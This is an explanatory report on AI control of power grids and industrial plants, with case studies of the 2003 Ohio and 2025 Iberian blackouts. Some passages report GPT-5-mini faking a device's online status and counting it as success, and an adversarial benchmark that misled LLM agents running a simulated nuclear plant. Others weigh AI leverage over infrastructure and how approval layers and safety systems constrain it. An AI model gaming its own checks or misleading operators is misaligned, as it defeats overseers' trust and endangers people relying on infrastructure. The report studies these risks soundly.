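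The strongest claim of closed-loop control comes from a State Grid pilot in Xinchang, a county in the same province. The pilot uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. On 12 June 2026, solar panels produced so much electricity that power began to flow from the local network back towards the main grid. According to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), the AI agent instantly ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines were operating, which ended the reverse flow.

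If Xinhua's report is accurate, an AI decided how much electricity power stations should produce and sent the orders. But Xinhua is a state news agency relaying a state company's success story, and it does not say whether a person confirmed the commands. The words "instantly" and "automatically" suggest that nobody did, though an operator could have approved the whole sequence with one click. Xinhua also reports that the share of local renewable power put to use rose by about 32 per cent in a year, but it does not separate the AI's contribution from the effects of weather or new equipment.

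The stakes in Xinchang were also low. Lines at these voltages serve towns and villages, so a mistake would probably have caused a local outage that staff could fix the same day. The agent also appears to have a narrow task and no wider goals for which it could use its authority as leverage. Language models could more plausibly have wider goals, but in the projects described here they mostly give advice.

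Chinese specialists describe more cautious use of AI than the company does. Gao Hongchao, who works on the country's national research project on virtual power plants, said in Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that current law cannot assign responsibility for an AI's errors. He said a grid that puts reliability first therefore cannot make full use of AI for dispatch and mostly uses it to assist people. Xinchang could be an exception that the company allows because so little can go wrong there. The legal obstacle may be temporary, since the government wants at least five specialised language models deeply embedded in the energy sector by 2027.

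| System | Can it act? | Live use | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California ISO outage tool | No, it reviews and recommends | Yes, in production | Its vendor (Khuhro) |
| GridMind | No | None reported | Its developer (Argonne National Laboratory) |
| PNNL and Amazon tools | No, they support decisions | No, research centre only | AZoM |
| aLLarMa | No, it explains and suggests | Public demonstration | Its developer (EPRI) |
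| Qihang, Jiaxing | It calls staff and sends repair orders; a person dispatches | Yes | State Grid, through China Daily |
| Guangming, Shanghai | Unclear | Yes | State media (CRI) |
| Xinchang agent | Reportedly yes | Pilot | State media (Xinhua) |

### Batteries and virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a collection of batteries, building equipment and factory loads that software manages as if they were one power station. When the grid is short of power, the software calculates how much each participant can contribute and signals their equipment to discharge or use less. Nobody could manage thousands of small devices by hand, so these systems have been automatic from the start. Software runs a grid battery on a single site in a similar way, charging it when power is cheap and discharging it when power is scarce. Ordinary optimisation software can run both, and AI mainly improves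 the forecasts.

In China, the virtual power plants of Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong include storage at data centres and should cut peak demand by 3.5 gigawatts (GW) in 2026, according to a business outlet quoted by Dialogue Earth. That is about the output of three or four large power stations. Shenzhen used AI more than 150 times between 2023 and 2025 to reduce peak load. Gao, who is much less impressed than the companies, says the use of AI in virtual power plants is "at a very early stage" and current projects have few good results.

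Data centres are becoming flexible consumers of electricity. Dir.bg's *OpenAI ще намалява потреблението на центровете си за данни* describes an agreement between OpenAI and the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 GW of supply. Under the agreement, OpenAI's site can cut its consumption by up to 1 GW in less than a minute. Google, Nvidia and the start-up Emerald AI formed an alliance in September 2026 to develop more such sites.

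A rapid change of 1 GW is as large as the loss of a big generator, which system operators already plan for. It would be harder for them to cope if software errors changed power at several sites of that size in the same direction at once, and a shared controller makes that possible even if it contains no AI.

RAND, a US research organisation, modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by around 10 per cent. Shifting consumption to cheaper hours improved reserves but hardly changed prices.

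Zhang Shuwei, an economist at the Draworld Centre, told Dialogue Earth that when electricity demand is 1,000 and supply is 800, choosing where to cut 200 is a value judgement that AI does not remove. An AI that makes this choice would have a subtler form of leverage, because it would decide who receives electricity, although most virtual power plants can influence only customers who have signed up.

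### When many operators use AI

RAND also studied what might happen if AI spread among the companies that run generators and supply customers. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025) adapts an existing model in which each company chooses how much power to produce or take. Companies pursue their own profit, but all pay a penalty when supply and demand do not match. The researchers varied the number of AI users from one to twelve on each side of the market and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting.

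No real AI took part. The researchers assumed that a company with AI could consider every possible output level, while a company without it considered only levels close to its current one. Each company then chose at random, with better options more likely:

**Probability of option a = exp(T × u(a)) / sum of exp(T × u) over all the options considered**

Here u is the payoff the company expects from an option, and T sets how strongly it prefers the best one. Bad choices are rare under this rule, but they do occur. If T times u is 7 lower for a drastic option than for the best one, a company choosing between just those two will pick the drastic one about once in 1,100 decisions, which is often enough to matter in a run of 1,000 steps.

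In simulations with few AI users, the system's total welfare rose steadily. With more AI users, welfare rose faster, but a growing share of simulations fell into a much worse state. A company without AI could make only small mistakes, which others could easily correct. A company with AI could occasionally switch to a very different output, and the next company to move often couldn't compensate. With more AI users, there were also fewer cautious companies to act as a buffer.

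The result depends on this one advantage. When Tapia and colleagues instead gave AI users faster decisions, better communications or a stronger preference for the best option, the system did not deteriorate in the same way. It also stayed stable when they restricted AI users to small steps, though its final score was lower than with a few unrestricted users. They therefore propose limiting how far an AI can move equipment at once.

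RAND's public summary attributes the slide to human operators struggling to make sense of unexpected moves, but the model does not represent this confusion, only limits on how far each company can adjust. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and its researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from. The paper gives a plausible reason for caution about wide-ranging automatic control, but does not estimate how many AI users would be too many on a real grid.

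### Language models as operators

*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested real models on a much smaller network, the devices in one simulated house. Nine language models had to prepare the house for a power cut, ration its stored energy during the cut and restore its devices afterwards. Each model faced 45 outages, with four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none, under each of two sets of instructions, for a total of 810 runs.

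With the basic instructions, the best model repaired 96 per cent of the faults and the worst only 20 per cent. The researchers then had a program rewrite the instructions to improve the results. With the new instructions, most models ended the outage with more charge in the car battery but supplied less of the power that critical devices needed, a trade nobody had asked for. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the most capable models, raised the remaining charge from 20 to 28 per cent, but the share of critical demand it met fell from 84 to 62 per cent. On a real grid, a similar rewording could change which customers an AI protects.

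One model switched off a fridge labelled "critical". Another, GPT-5-mini, could not reconnect a television plug, so it sent a message that marked the plug as online and later treated that status as proof of success. None of the nine models was among the strongest of 2026. A more capable model might avoid such mistakes, but it might also be better at hiding them.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, took a different approach and assumed that the model could not be trusted. Their assistant answers operators' questions using a digital twin, a computer model of the Greek transmission grid with real measurements. Between the language model and everything else sits a layer of ordinary software that enforces four rules:

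- The model can use only tools on an approved list.
- It can take only a fixed number of steps per request.
- Nothing with an outside effect happens until an operator approves it.
- Every number the operator sees comes straight from the underlying calculations.

The researchers gave the assistant 118 tasks five times each. It completed 93.7 per cent of these 590 runs, and no run broke the rules. The rules also held in 1,416 runs with four different models. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model carried out all 45 actions that should have needed approval. Most of these were ordinary requests and nothing now told the model to wait, so it was not defying anyone.

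The assistant broke no rules in 1,416 test runs, but its true compliance rate could still be as low as about 99.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The researchers calculate this lower bound as 0.05^(1/n), where *n* is the number of clean runs. At that rate, an assistant handling 500 requests a day could break a rule about once a day. The true rate may be far better, but live requests will also differ from the test tasks. The assistant is a prototype, and in the tests a program played the operator and approved every proposal, so the results don't show how carefully a tired dispatcher would read the proposals.

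Mylonas and colleagues compared seven other grid assistants, including GridMind and aLLarMa, and found that none of their published descriptions mentioned an approval step enforced by software. They caution that the systems may have one that the descriptions omit.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) put a team of five language-model agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power station while an adversary tried to mislead them over several rounds of messages. Attacks counted as successful only if the plant lost a critical safety function, which happened in 8.7 to 12.1 per cent of sessions, depending on the model. Extra safeguards that helped one model sometimes made another more vulnerable.

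The four models failed at similar rates but in different sessions. None of the 149 attacks defeated all four models, but about a third defeated at least one. This is roughly what chance would produce if each model failed independently 10 per cent of the time, since at least one of the four would then fail in 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, of cases. Control rooms that used different models would therefore rarely fail on the same message, whereas copies of one model might well do so. The experiment did not examine whether different models would also differ in their goals.

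### Error, unpredictability and misalignment

Most of these failures are errors that serve no goal of the model's. For example, the Greek assistant sometimes fetched the solar figure when the operator had asked for wind, or chose the wrong hour. The usual remedies of better data, tests and checks should reduce such errors.

A system that is accurate on average can still behave unpredictably. The smart-home agents changed their priorities when their instructions changed, and RAND's simulated companies destabilised the market although each pursued its own profit as expected. Operators can guard against this by limiting the changes an AI can make at once, even if they don't know why it behaves as it does.

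Neither problem requires an AI with unwanted goals. The closest case is GPT-5-mini satisfying its check with a false status message instead of repairing the plug. Even that looks more like a poor shortcut in an assigned task than an attempt to gain influence, much like the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack.

The tests were also not designed to find hidden goals, and a high score would not rule them out, since the influence-seeking systems Christiano describes would score well too. Mylonas and colleagues' approval rule would stop such a system from acting alone. But a misaligned assistant could obey all four rules and still mislead an operator by choosing which accurate figures to show. The Greek assistant picked the wrong data or settings by mistake in 11 of 310 runs, and the researchers plan to find out next whether human operators notice such errors.

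## How much of industrial process control do AI systems handle today?

AI has more direct control over process plants than over power grids. In a few refineries, chemical works and gas plants, it moves valves by itself around the clock while operators watch. But each of these controllers performs a narrow task. The best-documented one runs two valves on a single distillation column.

Most AI in plants still only analyses data for people. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi of the automation company Yokogawa distinguishes closed-loop AI that enters set points into the conventional controllers from closed-loop AI that bypasses those controllers and positions the valves directly.

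### How a controller learns to run a plant

Yokogawa's controllers use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that State Grid also uses in Xinchang. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, set out the general problem. At each step the software reads the state of the process, x, which might include temperatures and liquid levels, and chooses an action such as a valve position. Each step has a cost, φ, which could combine the steam used with the distance of a liquid level from its target. Training looks for the rule for choosing actions that solves

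**minimise E[φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + …], subject to P(xₜ within limits) ≥ 1 − δₜ**

where E is the average over random disturbances and δ is the accepted chance of leaving the limits at a given step. If δ were 0.1 per cent and the controller acted every 15 minutes, it could leave the limits about once every ten days and still satisfy the formula.

Many standard methods are less strict than this. Some only keep average violations over many runs below a set threshold, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. Others add a penalty to the cost whenever the process leaves its limits. If leaving them saves steam worth six points and the penalty is five, the best policy is to leave them. Engineers have to choose the penalty carefully, and even a well-chosen one doesn't guarantee that the process will stay within its limits.

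An untrained controller makes bad mistakes, so engineers train it on a simulator. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed Yokogawa's algorithm, FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), from a method for training robots. Yokogawa says the algorithm usually needs only about 30 learning trials. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan explains that the controller receives a reward as the process approaches the desired state and a penalty as it moves away.

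The result depends on how closely the simulator matches the plant. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a version of the procedure in which AI builds the simulator from two years of plant records. Such a simulator may be unreliable under conditions that did not occur in those years.

Engineers then test the trained controller against past operating data, especially data from times when something went wrong. They can see what it would have done, but not how the plant would have responded. Bloor and colleagues explain that most industrial controllers react to the same readings in the same way, so their records contain no examples of a different reaction. Records of manual operation are more varied, but they can't show the effect of a move that no operator tried. The later checks, on live data and with operators entering the AI's settings by hand, therefore matter more.

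### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi plant in Japan makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Waste heat from other processes supplies part of the column's heat, and steam supplies the rest. The amount of waste heat and the weather both vary.

According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report that Yokogawa sponsored, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control loops and model-based optimisers had not solved this problem. Yokogawa and the plant's owner at the time, JSR, chose this column because they did not want to replace automation that already worked.

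After the training in simulation, operators spent six months reviewing the AI's recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. Engineers connected the AI to the plant's control system only after this period. Fixed rules limited what it could do, and the existing alarms, emergency shutdowns and interlocks (automatic rules that block unsafe actions) stayed active. Operators could switch the AI off at any time and return to normal control.

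Yokogawa (2022) reports that the AI ran the two valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with basically no human intervention, and that all the product was fit to ship. At their earlier pace, operators would have made more than 3,000 adjustments in that time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of staff recalls that several operators phoned him during the test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

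The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year. In March 2023 ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's synthetic rubber business, formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) claims that the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control and remained stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. An ENEOS Materials manager said in 2026 that the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

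These are all company figures, and no independent assessment appears to be public. The 40 per cent applies only to the steam that keeps the liquid level steady, so the saving for the whole plant must be smaller. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown, which is hard to reconcile with its later case study, which says a more stable version took over in April 2022. They may refer to different shutdowns. The best evidence that the controller works is probably that ENEOS Materials still uses it, since staff could have gone back to the old method at any time.

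### Larger units at Kawasaki and Fadhili

At its Kawasaki refinery, the oil company ENEOS uses a different AI system, built with the Japanese firm Preferred Networks. The system has run a butadiene unit since January 2023, according to ENEOS (2023), and a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024. ENEOS (2024) reports that the AI on the crude unit, which has as many as 930 sensors to monitor, adjusts 13 valves at once to control 24 key quantities. Crude distillation is the first main step in a refinery and supplies most of the later ones, so a mistake there would matter more than one on the Yokkaichi column. ENEOS says the AI is more stable and efficient than manual operation, but this too is the company's own judgement.

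Yokogawa's largest published project is at Fadhili, a gas plant owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco. The companies announced it on 29 October 2025, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. Several FKDPP controllers work together on the unit that uses amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Yokogawa calls them agents, but they are trained controllers like the one at Yokkaichi and do not use language models. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes a rollout to one part of the unit at a time that left the plant's safety functions intact.

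Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports savings of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam and about 5 per cent in electricity. The companies called these results initial and were still carrying out a detailed evaluation. As with Yokkaichi, no outside assessment seems to be available. The amount of amine and steam such a unit needs varies with the weather and the composition of the incoming gas, so a short comparison could overstate or understate the AI's contribution.

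More plants may start using AI control. It became a standard function of CENTUM, Yokogawa's main control system, in a version that went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written summary that nobody checked before publication, adds that the function runs inside the same controllers as the ordinary control loops and that Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. That total includes decades of older products, so it doesn't show how many plants will use the AI.

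Gopalakrishnan estimates that a typical installation still takes one to two years, most of it spent on testing. Controllers are trained separately on different plants, so they are not copies of one model, which makes correlated defection less of a concern. However, they share the supplier's software, so a faulty update could affect many of them at once.

### Suppliers that keep AI advisory

Emerson, an American company that sells control systems for power stations and water plants, uses conventional software rather than AI to control equipment, because conventional software follows predefined logic and behaves predictably. Its AI virtual advisor searches plant documents, detects anomalies and recommends actions, according to Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* The language-model agents that Emerson announced in December 2026 are further removed from the equipment. They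 help engineers with simulations and help refinery planners decide which crude oil to buy, according to Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026).

Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER magazine that software whose answers vary slightly each time may be fine for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant. He also thinks operators need to be able to trace and verify each decision and should keep the final say. Both suppliers have an interest in presenting AI as an addition to the systems they already sell, while Yokogawa has an interest in the opposite view. The disagreement with Yokogawa is narrower than it looks, because Koch's objection to variable answers applies mainly to language models. A trained controller like FKDPP can be consistent and still make moves that its operators find hard to explain.

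Koch's main example is Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast. The operator, Aker BP, plans to start production in 2027 and to run three platforms from a control room in Stavanger. Two of the platforms will normally have nobody on board, and the company hopes to leave the third empty at times. The AI, which is mostly still being planned, would detect anomalies, rank tasks and draw up shift plans. Aker BP eventually wants to be able to start the whole field with one button.

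Remote operation may affect leverage more than these AI tools do. If the control room lost control of an unstaffed platform, nobody would be there to close a valve by hand. Koch says technicians may have to fly hundreds of kilometres by helicopter in an emergency.

### What the safety system leaves open

An AI that optimises production cannot overrule a plant's safety instrumented system if engineers have kept the two separate. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical plant with this separation, containing a reactor and a distillation column. Language-model agents could change set points, reduce production or start standby pumps, but they could not alter or bypass the plant's 11 safety functions. When a reading passed its limit, the safety function replaced the agents' commands with its own.

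All 11 safety functions monitor temperature, pressure or the amount of liquid in a vessel. None monitors product quality, energy use or wear, so in a plant like this the safety system would not react if a badly designed optimiser made product that customers would reject, wasted steam or wore out a valve by moving it constantly. Staff would probably notice poor quality quickly, because the simulated plant has separate alarms for it, but wear could go unnoticed for much longer.

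The safety system also does little to protect output, because stopping the plant is one of its main ways of keeping people safe. Six of its 11 functions shut down the simulated plant. An AI that ran a process too close to its limits would therefore be more likely to cause repeated shutdowns than an explosion. Even the protection against explosions depends on working equipment, since a safety system cannot open a stuck valve.

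### How long a plant stays down

Operators have to restart a plant after a safety shutdown. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, a safety function stays active until the reading returns to normal and someone resets it. In a real plant, operators then have to bring pumps, compressors and other equipment back in the right order.

Koch writes that a single misstep while stopping or starting an offshore field can lose the operator up to a week of production. This is a supplier's upper figure, and it does not carry over directly to onshore refineries, chemical plants or gas plants, where the time lost depends on how many units stopped, whether they cooled down and whether anything broke. Operators also have good reason not to hurry a restart. According to a headline in Gas Processing News, a blast during a restart at a giant liquefied natural gas site in Qatar injured dozens of people and left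 18 missing.

The outage in GovAI's $100 billion scenario also lasts a week. But when a plant stops for a week, its owner usually bears most of the loss, and the owner can switch off the AI rather than concede anything to it.

### One plant compared with a grid

Chemical plants aren't linked by anything like the shared frequency that can spread a disturbance across a power grid within seconds. If the Yokkaichi column stopped, tyre makers could draw on their stocks of rubber or buy from another producer, and no other plant would have to shut down that day.

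Gas and water plants are different because many people and businesses depend on each one. Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous and corrosive, so a gas plant that cannot remove it may have to stop supplying homes, factories and power stations. Losing a large gas plant could contribute to an electricity shortage. Stored gas and other plants can make up for some of the loss, and water towers can supply a town for a while after its treatment works stops. These reserves give staff time to take back control, while a grid gives them almost none. But the reserves eventually run out, and they would cover less of the loss if many plants stopped together.

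Fadhili comes closest to giving a controller this kind of influence, because its AI, FKDPP, acts directly on a process that many customers may rely on. But FKDPP lacks most of what an AI would need for leverage, most importantly a goal that people could help it achieve. It is a narrow optimiser that turns readings into valve positions to score well on a fixed measure, and it has no plans of its own and no way to make demands. A poorly chosen measure could make it wasteful or cause shutdowns, but engineers would handle that as they would any faulty controller.

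### If general-purpose agents supervised the controllers

Researchers are already designing language-model agents that would sit above the ordinary controllers. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes agents that propose control moves and test them on a simulated plant first. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), language models suit decisions that need broad judgement, such as whether to respond to a cooling failure by cutting production or by demanding more cooling.

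Companies could save money with such agents. Vyas and Mercangöz tested 20 combinations of faults on their simulated plant. Without agents, 18 ended in a shutdown, at an assumed cost of $399,000. For three of the four language models, agents with a check on each proposed action cut the shutdowns to between 5 and 8 and recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss.

The choice of check mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 shutdowns with no check, 7 when fixed rules screened its proposals, and 15 when a language model judged them, so AI supervision was worse than none for this model. The results are weak evidence of performance in a live plant, because the simulation paused while the agents were deciding. All four models were also small, and stronger ones might judge better.

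A general-purpose agent would change the risk because, unlike FKDPP, it could know what the plant produces, who depends on it and what its owners plan to do, and could connect its work to some wider aim. Many plants might also use copies of the same model, whereas each FKDPP controller learns its own plant. An agent could also explain its decisions to operators and persuade them to accept bad ones. The safety system would still limit the physical danger, but an agent with authority over production could reduce supply without coming near a safety limit.

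Staff could still switch the agent off and run the plant with the ordinary controllers. How well they would manage depends on their experience, which is becoming scarcer. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the falling number of experienced operators as a reason for developing the Kawasaki system. Companies that adopt AI because they lack people who can run a plant by hand may find it harder each year to do without it.

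## How does a small fault become a regional blackout?

A fault on one line can black out a region if the remaining lines and power stations cannot make up for its loss. The result is a cascade, in which each disconnection overloads or disturbs the rest of the grid and causes the next. Operators follow the N-1 rule so that no single loss can start a cascade.

### Three lines to a city

Suppose three identical lines run side by side to a city, each rated at 500 MW. The power divides among them according to the laws of physics, without anyone directing it. Because the lines are identical, each carries an equal share.

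When the city draws 900 MW, each line carries 300 MW. If a falling tree takes out one line, the other two carry 450 MW each and the city notices nothing. When the city draws 1,200 MW, each line carries 400 MW, still only 80 per cent of its rating. But now the loss of one line puts 600 MW on each of the other two. Both overload and trip, and the city goes dark. The three lines can securely carry only as much as two of them could carry alone:

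**secure limit = (3 − 1) × 500 MW = 1,000 MW**

No meter shows an overload at 1,200 MW. The danger appears only when the energy management system simulates losing a line.

Each failure also lowers the secure limit. If one line fails while the city is drawing 900 MW over all three, two lines remain and the limit falls to 500 MW. A second failure would put all 900 MW on the last line. North American rules in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state where it could survive another failure. In this example, they could raise output at power stations inside the city or, if that was not enough, cut off some customers.

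An overloaded line usually takes time to fail. Many lines can carry more than their normal limit, up to an emergency rating, for a limited time. Above that rating, the metal heats up, stretches and sags, and the line may touch a tree and short-circuit. This can take minutes. Later in a cascade, collapsing voltage and surges of power can trip relays within seconds.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The August 2003 blackout, the largest in North American history, began with lines that were not overloaded. It interrupted 61,800 MW of demand and left about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without power, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

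The trouble started around Cleveland and Akron, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. At 13:31 it lost a large generating unit, and its staff did not check what another failure would do. The grid still met the N-1 rule, but by a smaller margin.

At 14:14 the alarm program in FirstEnergy's energy management system stalled while processing an event. New readings queued behind it, and the control room received no further alarms. Nothing warned the operators that the program had failed, so they took the silence to mean that all was well.

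The server running the program failed at 14:41. A backup took over automatically, but the stalled program was transferred to it, and it failed 13 minutes later. A backup machine protects against faulty hardware, but not against a software fault that is transferred to it. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw all its programs running. The alarms were still not working, but the technicians did not ask the control room about them.

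Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched trees that had grown too tall:

- At 15:05 the Harding–Chamberlin line failed while carrying 44 per cent of its rated load.
- At 15:32 the Hanna–Juniper line failed at 88 per cent.
- At 15:41 the Star–South Canton line failed at 93 per cent of its emergency rating.

The first of these failures broke the N-1 rule, because losing Hanna–Juniper would now overload another line. Hanna–Juniper failed 26 minutes later, so even operators with working alarms would have had less than the half-hour the rule allowed them.

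FirstEnergy's operators received warnings by telephone. The neighbouring utility AEP called at 14:32 about a brief trip on a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19, received the same answer and dismissed its own readings as a fluke. A nuclear power station reported voltage spikes three times in about ten minutes. FirstEnergy's operators did not begin to recognise what was happening until about 15:45, and more than ten minutes later they still thought the main problem was on AEP's system.

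Other organisations had some of the information but could not put it together. MISO, which oversaw reliability in the region, received data about the first line failure as changes in individual circuit breakers, and its software did not connect these to a lost line. Its state estimator had also stopped giving usable results because its model still included another line that had failed earlier. AEP asked for 350 MW of relief on the Star–South Canton line, but such requests were usually for 25 to 50 MW, so staff stopped to check why this one was so large. The line failed about six minutes after the request.

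The Task Force found that this relief would hardly have helped. Only cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron could have reduced the load enough. The Task Force simulated removing 500 MW and then 1,000 MW of demand before 15:41. The cuts might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but they would have kept the next important line, Sammis–Star, in service. 1,000 MW is only 1.6 per cent of the demand that the blackout eventually cut off.

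Nobody cut off those customers, and the diverted power overloaded the lower-voltage lines in northern Ohio, which failed one after another. Sammis–Star tripped at 16:05:57. Less than five minutes later, the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid and began to break into islands. By 16:12 the collapse was almost over. For almost two hours between the alarm failure and the loss of Sammis–Star, FirstEnergy's operators could have stopped the cascade by cutting off a modest amount of demand. In the roughly six minutes after the line tripped, they could do very little.

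In the 2003 blackout, some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The Task Force cites estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the total cost in the United States. That is $80 to $200 for each of the 50 million people affected, though this count includes Canadians, whose losses the estimates leave out. The figure of $143 per person derived from GovAI's scenario is in the same range, but it covers one day, while the 2003 figure covers the whole outage.

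NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the collapse to people and organisations that failed to act, for example by letting the trees grow, and not to the alarm program or the trees themselves. That is a fair judgement about responsibility, but the alarm failure still mattered a great deal because it removed the operators' main reason to act while action could have helped.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

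The Iberian collapse began with voltage that was too high, partly because some lines were carrying too little power, whereas the lines in Ohio had failed under too much load. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators and regulators, and its leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect.

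Power and voltage on the European grid oscillated twice in the half-hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol, which included reducing Spain's exports and connecting more lines. These steps calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, since a lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it uses. The voltage was still within Spain's limits at that point.

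Spain's grid operators could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to connect them by hand. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly pushed the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators did not connect the rest in time.

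| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb; over the next 48 seconds large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, taking away 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, taking away 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
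| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France have tripped, as have those to Morocco |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, shuts down |

Digital Substation puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped. More than 50 million people lost power, and restoring supply in Spain took up to 16 hours.

The plants made matters worse as they left because they had been absorbing reactive power. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that the reactive power they absorbed (Q) was always the same fraction of the power they produced (P):

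**Q = P × tan(arccos(power factor))**

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that, at a power factor of 0.98, the ratio of reactive power absorbed to active power produced is about 0.2. The 500 MW fall in output therefore removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption. The voltage was already rising, so the grid needed more absorption, but the plants provided less because their absorption was tied to their output. The Granada trip immediately removed another 165 MVAr. The voltage rose further and protective devices disconnected other plants, with each disconnection making the next more likely.

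Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, but high voltage drove this cascade, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe's grid. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

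The panel found several reasons why Spain had too little of that capacity when it mattered:

- Some conventional power stations failed to provide the voltage support that the rules required of them, and paid no penalty for it.
- Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420, so little or no margin remained before plants would disconnect.
- Protection at many plants did not match the rules or the needs of the grid, and some plants disconnected sooner than they should have.
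- Small rooftop solar systems also switched off, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

Bialek (2026) adds that only ten conventional plants were supplying dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south, where the cascade began.

The blackout revived a dispute over Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear power stations. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the government and some experts reject the claim that renewables exposed the grid to collapse. The panel found that wind and solar plants did contribute to the voltage rise, but mainly because Spanish rules had them run at a fixed power factor. Such plants can control voltage if operators set them up to. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said the findings showed no sign of a cyberattack, according to an October 2025 report in The Sun Malaysia.

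The grid had looked safe that morning because, according to Digital Substation, all the operators' calculations showed that it met the N-1 rule. Albustami and Taha explain that the usual calculation could miss the danger because it checks only where flows and voltages on the main grid settle. It does not check the voltage inside each wind or solar plant, where many protective devices take their measurements, during the first moments of a disturbance. Their program predicts those voltages and caught every dangerous event in simulations, including one on a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. They also tested it with incomplete information, but not with the missing data of a real control room.

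ENTSO-E's scale for classifying incidents similarly did not count Spain's high voltage as a violation. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, and a section of the final report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) shows that Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent too high for only 16 seconds.

### How common are very large blackouts?

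Two collapses of about 50 million people within 22 years may look like freak events. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues studied the records of real blackouts and found that large ones are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. Under a normal distribution most blackouts would be close to the average size, and one that was ten standard deviations larger would have a chance of about 1 in 10²³. The records fit a power law better:

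**P(size > x) is proportional to 1 / xᵃ**

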